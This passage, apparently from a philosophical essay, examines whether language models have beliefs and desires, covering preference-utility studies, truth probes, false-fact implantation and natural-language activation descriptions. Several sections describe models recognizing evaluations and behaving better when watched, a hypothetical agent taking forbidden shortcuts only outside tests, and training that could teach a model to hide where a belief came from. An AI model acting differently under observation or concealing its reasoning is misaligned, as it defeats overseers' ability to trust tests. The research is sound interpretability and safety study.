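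Instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a question can produce a very different answer. One reply is that each session creates a new agent, so the agent in a session about chess need not share any goals with the agent in a session about poetry. Another is that the model has a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different answers, some of them lies, to achieve it. But "it wanted to please the user" could explain almost any answer after the fact, just as "it wanted to fall" could explain why an apple drops. The desire to please explains an answer only if we can predict which answer will please a particular user.

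### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers can ask a model to make thousands of choices and look for a set of values that would explain them, rather than interpreting conversations one at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled the answers independently, and calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

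They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The closer a model's choices come to such a formula, the more coherent its preferences are.

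More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as decision theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore partly predicted answers in a different format from the one used to fit them.

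Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. An interpreter must then decide which of these two conflicting pieces of verbal behavior is better evidence of what the model values.

The wording of the question makes this harder. A comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a later study of the same kind, distinguishes asking a model which statement would be happier news from asking what it would choose if its choice had an effect. Suppose a model values the end of a drought at 10 and a pet parrot at 1. If it is 95% sure that the drought will end, that news is worth only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If it is only 1% sure of getting a parrot, news of the parrot is worth 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. The model could pick the parrot as the better news while valuing the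 end of the drought ten times as much. As with Karl's umbrella, one choice reflects both a belief and a desire, and the interpreter has to separate them. The commenter expects the framing to change the sizes of such exchange rates, and probably their directions, but thinks that models have reasonably consistent ethical preferences.

To separate a model's beliefs from its preferences, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, elicit its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which costs would make the decision rational. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient who has a 20% chance of a disease but not one who has a 5% chance. If it is minimizing expected cost, it must rate a missed case as between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This method applies Lewis's Rationalization Principle with the credences already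 supplied, and it works only if the model acts on the probabilities it states.

### Why it is hard to pay a model for honesty

With people, economists can make honesty pay. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a rule that pays a forecaster who announces a credence x in some claim:

- 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true
- 1 − x² dollars if the claim is false

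Suppose the forecaster's real credence is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 earns 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Announcing 1 earns 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, for an average of 0.70. In general, a forecaster with credence p who announces x expects to earn (x − p)² less than by announcing p, so a forecaster who wants to make the most money on average should announce p.

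A language model cannot receive the money that a scoring rule pays for accurate forecasts, and might not care about it if it could. Developers can use the same rule as a reward in training, but then the model learns to make forecasts that match what happens. This may improve its forecasts without revealing what credences it had before training.

*Do LLMs have desires* describes a way to test whether any incentive makes a model try harder. The experimenters first needed tasks on which more effort was possible. Telling models to give their absolute best effort did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve some writing, including grant abstracts and translations from Chinese. The experimenters then used paired choices to find out which outcomes the models prefer, so that they could offer those as incentives. If a model wrote better abstracts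 when offered outcomes it had ranked highly, its ranking would be guiding its work as well as its answers about preferences.

Herrmann and Levinstein had other reasons for thinking that behavior provides too little evidence. Models have no bodies, share no evolutionary history with us and, they wrote in 2024, "do not engage in long-term planning". The claim about planning is now out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide large tasks into smaller ones, work across many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. In 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If an agent searches for a missing file, creates it and runs the test again, we can check the beliefs we have ascribed to it at each step.

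Goldstein and Levinstein still have three reservations about these agents. The agents' goals come from the user, they start each session without memories, and training may have given them a patchwork of shallow tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first reservation seems weak, because employees also take their goals from instructions and still have beliefs about how to carry them out. The third is a better reason for doubt, because an agent can work on one task for hours without showing what it would do if the user's instructions conflicted with its training.

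Longer tasks do not solve the problem of payment either. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model instead, and give four standards an internal state should meet.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Lewis thought that what people are disposed to say normally shows what they believe, except when they have a reason to deceive. This exception is a problem for a radical interpreter, who has to know something about a subject's desires before deciding whether to trust what it says about its beliefs.

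Suppose an agent wants to take a forbidden shortcut. It gains 5 from the shortcut in real use but loses 20 in a test, because the developers would notice and retrain it. Taking the shortcut is then its best choice only if its credence that it is in a test is below 0.2. If its credence is 0.9 whenever it is in a test, it will never take the shortcut in one, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish it from an agent that has no wish to take shortcuts.

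Some models remark during a test that they are probably being evaluated. A model can recognize a test without having a reason to deceive, and it might behave the same way if it didn't recognize the test. But good behavior in a test that the model recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Developers can make tests more realistic or study real use, where the two agents in the example would behave differently.

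### Quasi-beliefs

Much of this evidence is useful even to someone who rejects interpretivism. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers notes that most philosophers do not think the right kind of behavior is enough for belief, so he applies the interpretivist's definition to a new term, "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret it, based on its behavior and using an appropriate scheme, as believing that thing. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs can still agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Paris is in France, and use this to predict what it will write.

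Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term is too broad to capture what distinguishes a modern language model from ELIZA, and adds that we will eventually have to find out whether models have real beliefs.

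Chalmers replies that the definition is only a stipulation, not a theory of belief, so a vacuum cleaner with quasi-beliefs is no counterexample to it. This is a fair reply, but the stipulation leaves open what counts as "an appropriate scheme", and working that out is the hardest part of interpretation. An interpreter could not tell from the chess program's moves alone whether it quasi-desired to win or to lose, so interpreting quasi-beliefs requires the same further constraints, such as charity, as interpreting real beliefs.

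Congdon also objects that one prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite quasi-beliefs. Congdon thinks something that changes so easily is closer to a prediction about the current text than to a psychological state. Chalmers expects objections based on instability, and replies that a core of consistent behavior is enough for a model to have some quasi-beliefs, even if it lacks them on subjects where it is inconsistent. The results of Mazeika and colleagues support him to some extent, because preferences that changed at random between samples would have produced many more cycles. But they mainly changed the order of each question's options, and did not ask the models to answer as villains.

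### Whose beliefs they are

Attributing beliefs on the basis of behavior requires deciding what has them. The model itself is one candidate, but Chalmers points out that its weights are only numbers until a computer uses them. The computer is a poor candidate too, because it serves many users at once and a conversation can move between machines. He also considers a virtual copy of the model that runs on several machines, but a company can switch models during a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user is talking to. He settles on the thread, a series of computing steps, each of which inherits the record of the conversation so far. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this kind of entity to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart to the shopper.

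Congdon doubts that threads hold together so well. Some models use different weights for different words, and an engineer could alternate between two companies' models word by word. Congdon expects that the resulting text would still make sense, and suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single words. A thread that short would rarely include enough behavior for an interpreter to identify a belief.

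Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that gives another reason to attribute beliefs to the conversation rather than to the model. Helton holds that a believer must be able to change its mind when it meets strong evidence against a belief. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its answers can change when a user gives it new information. On Helton's view, the states that change during a conversation could be beliefs even if the states stored in the weights could not be.

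The third candidate is a character, such as a villain or the helpful assistant that most chatbots play by default. Suppose a user tells an agent to talk like a sailor who thinks the Earth is flat, and to work out how much fuel a plane needs to fly from London to Tokyo. The agent jokes about sailing off the edge, but calculates the distance on a globe. The jokes are evidence of what the sailor believes, and the calculation is evidence of what the agent relies on to get things done. An interpreter who assumed there was only one subject would have to say that it contradicts itself.

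The choice of subject also determines which behavior counts as evidence. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from many samples, which makes sense if the preferences belong to the model or to the assistant it usually plays. If each conversation is a different subject, they were surveying a population, and agreement among its members does not show that any one of them has a complete set of values. Lewis's later theory raises the same problem, because it holds that a state gets its content from what it does across the subject's kind. That kind could be the conversations of one model or the performances of one character by several models.

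## What a model's internal activity adds

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models because they thought behavior gave too little evidence of belief. A model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, information passes from earlier words to later ones. The vector for the last word of "Lima is in Peru" can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers can check whether this vector differs between true and false sentences.

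### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from another model's internal activity. To make a probe for truth, they run the language model on many sentences that they have labeled true or false, and record a vector for each. The probe receives the vectors and labels but never the sentences. A linear probe multiplies each number h in the vector by a weight w and adds up the results:

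score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until true sentences mostly score above zero and false ones below. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors. Researchers call it a truth direction if the probe also works on new sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

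A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) therefore recommend changing the model's internal state and seeing how its behavior changes. For example, when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

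In a 2023 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues combined both steps. They trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its activations what was on each square, such as a black tile on e4. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white tile on e4, the network chose moves that suited a white tile there. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the proposition. The activations carry information about the board, and the network uses that information to choose moves.

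The results depend on which concepts researchers look for. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes of a network trained on Othello give very different results if researchers classify tiles by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by color. A black tile belongs to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a probe can show which description fits the network better, whereas Quine's translators could not separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

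### Four standards for a belief-like state

Researchers know what a good representation of Othello would look like because the game has a small board and fixed rules. This is harder to know for beliefs, which can be about any subject. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

**Accuracy.** The beliefs a probe decodes should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. This standard is closer to Davidson's version of charity than to Lewis's, which credits a subject with the errors its evidence makes reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth because it is easier to test than reasonableness. It is hard to say which false claims a model could reasonably believe after training on most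 of the high-quality internet.

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on settled claims, and the true ones usually share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe might be detecting one of these properties instead of truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

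Later work suggests how this could happen. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues found that models track truth along two directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A simplified example uses one number for each direction:

| Sentence | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
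| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn to add the two numbers, since their sum perfectly separates true affirmative sentences from false ones. The sum is always 0 on negated sentences, so the probe would do no better than chance on them. A probe that used only the general direction would classify all four sentences correctly. This difference is probably not the whole explanation for the older probes' failures, because they failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

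The decoded beliefs should also be coherent. If a probe finds that the model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also find that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train probes without labels.

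Coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs. Suppose a probe reads a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation. The numbers would still sum to 1 if they were swapped, so checking their sum cannot distinguish the model's beliefs from their opposites, much as the chess program's moves could not show whether it wanted to win or lose. Checking sentences with "and" would reveal the swap, because the swapped credences would make "Paris is in France and Proust was French" at least as probable as "Paris is in France". But Herrmann and Levinstein think other states could still pass coherence checks, such as one that tracks what most people in the West believe.

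**Uniformity** means that the same way of decoding should work across topics, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Otherwise researchers could read only the beliefs they already knew how to check. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard for practical reasons, and accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal. Lewis's 1974 principles include nothing like it, although he later wanted one scheme to assign attitudes to all members of a subject's kind. The evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, but also argue that sufficiently large models represent truth in a clear, linear way.

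**Use.** The model should rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers alter its internal state to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it now recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its advice. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and found that altering its activations along the truth direction could change its treatment of a statement. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear.

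The effects of a belief depend on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they would give opposite answers. This standard resembles Lewis's principle of rationalization, but his interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires together. A researcher who tests a single state, however, may know too little about the model's goals to predict what changing that state should do.

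### Implanting false facts

Another way to test these methods is to give a model a false belief and compare it with the model's ordinary knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting** states the fact in the model's instructions. The researchers used the most convincing of 20 prompts.
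- **Mechanistic editing** directly changes the parts of the network associated with a fact.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then gave the models tasks to which the false fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Editing worked poorly, while prompting and document training both led models to use the false facts. But the prompted models often gave them up when challenged. In one test, the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept the false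 facts, except the most blatant ones. One of these models used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet could identify the law as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

Stubbornness is an imperfect sign of belief, because a believer should respond to good evidence. It is more useful to compare how firmly a model defends a claim with how firmly it defends facts it learned in ordinary training.

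Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe mostly classified these claims as true and the real facts as false. It did this for both prompted models and models trained on documents, so it did not detect the difference between the two that had been obvious when the researchers argued with them.

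A stricter test did better. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. Of the falsehoods implanted with documents, however, they missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may also have believed some of the falsehoods the probes caught, because the probes relied partly on how normal a claim seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

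Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact they put in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in the tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

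They raised the rate further by rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. They acknowledge that this reward could have taught the model to hide where it got the fact. They could no longer tell from its behavior whether it believed the fact or was going along with it, so they examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. This tool estimates which words the activity in a middle layer would make the model more likely to produce. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

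Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the models processed answers based on the implanted facts. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained models they were about as weak for false facts as for true ones. This is evidence that the trained models were not secretly rejecting the facts, but it doesn't show that they believed them. A reader absorbed in a novel may never think "this is false" and still not believe the story. The trained models also gave up their new facts more easily under pressure than models trained on documents about a single fact.

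### Translating activity into text

In all these experiments, researchers chose the claims in advance and knew which were true. Chalmers sees this as a serious limit on probes, because a thought log should also record attitudes that nobody anticipated, on subjects where nobody knows the answer. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without already knowing the system's goals. Feng and colleagues have made some progress by combining probes. One detects names, another detects countries, and a third matches them, so together they can produce a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

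Sparse autoencoders, another tool that Chalmers considers, do not need a list of claims. They describe each vector using a few features from a very large set. In one study of Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million features were active at a time, and just under half of the features seemed interpretable. But most of those correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions, so they do not show how "kill", "humans" and "not" combine. A model's written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but it can leave out or misstate what led to an answer.

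A newer method produces sentences from activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The training rewarded closer reconstructions. Nobody has to choose the claims in advance or know whether they are true. Anthropic used these descriptions when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

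This brings thought logging much closer, but the training rewards descriptions that make the vector easy to rebuild, whether or not they are accurate. The two copies could in principle use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their examples with other methods.

Interventions can help here too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it was good at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a vector associated with recognizing a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In principle, the same method could expose an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts only outside tests. The result is most convincing if subtracting unrelated vectors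 of the same size does not have this effect.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining networks completely and more into tools that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

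### Belief and acceptance

Even an accurate translation may not show what attitude a model has to a claim. Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four standards and still be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning a renovation may accept that it will cost the highest figure in the builder's estimate, although she believes it will probably cost less. She uses that figure to make decisions, and it fits with her other plans. But if a friend asked her to bet on the final bill, she would bet on a lower figure.

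Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. A probe that labels simple sentences as true or false doesn't show how a model's attitudes respond to new evidence or a new context. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behavior and vary the model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history.

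They support this with an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish react to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that such signals are mostly communication from other fish, whereas prey produce narrow ones. They discovered the mechanism that processes narrow signals only after they applied such signals to the fish.

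The experiments on implanted facts support part of this argument. The ordinary truth probe gave similar results for prompted models and models trained on documents. Only arguments and direct challenges showed that the prompted models held their facts less firmly. A good probe result in one setting is therefore not enough to establish belief.

Changes in behavior can be ambiguous too. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.95 that a backup is complete and is about to delete the original files. Checking the backup first would lower its utility by 1. If losing the files would lower its utility by 10, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent should delete them right away. If losing them would lower its utility by 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so it should check first. Someone who saw only the behavior might conclude that the agent had merely accepted that the backup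 was complete and stopped accepting it when the stakes rose, even though its credence stayed at 0.95.

Internal evidence could distinguish these explanations. If a probe for credences gave a reading near 0.95 in both cases, the agent's caution would be due to the stakes. If the reading fell when only the stakes had changed, the state would look more like an acceptance. Either conclusion would require the probe to work equally well in both settings, which its accuracy on simple sentences would not guarantee. The agent would also have to take the stakes seriously, which it might not do if it recognized that it was being tested.

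Combining the two kinds of evidence can therefore answer Friedman and Duede in principle, but it requires experiments designed to do so. Slocum and colleagues varied the arguments against a claim and the pressure on the model, but they did not systematically vary the stakes. If a state guided a model's behavior in many settings, changed with the evidence and stayed the same when only the stakes changed, it would behave like a belief by Friedman and Duede's own criteria.
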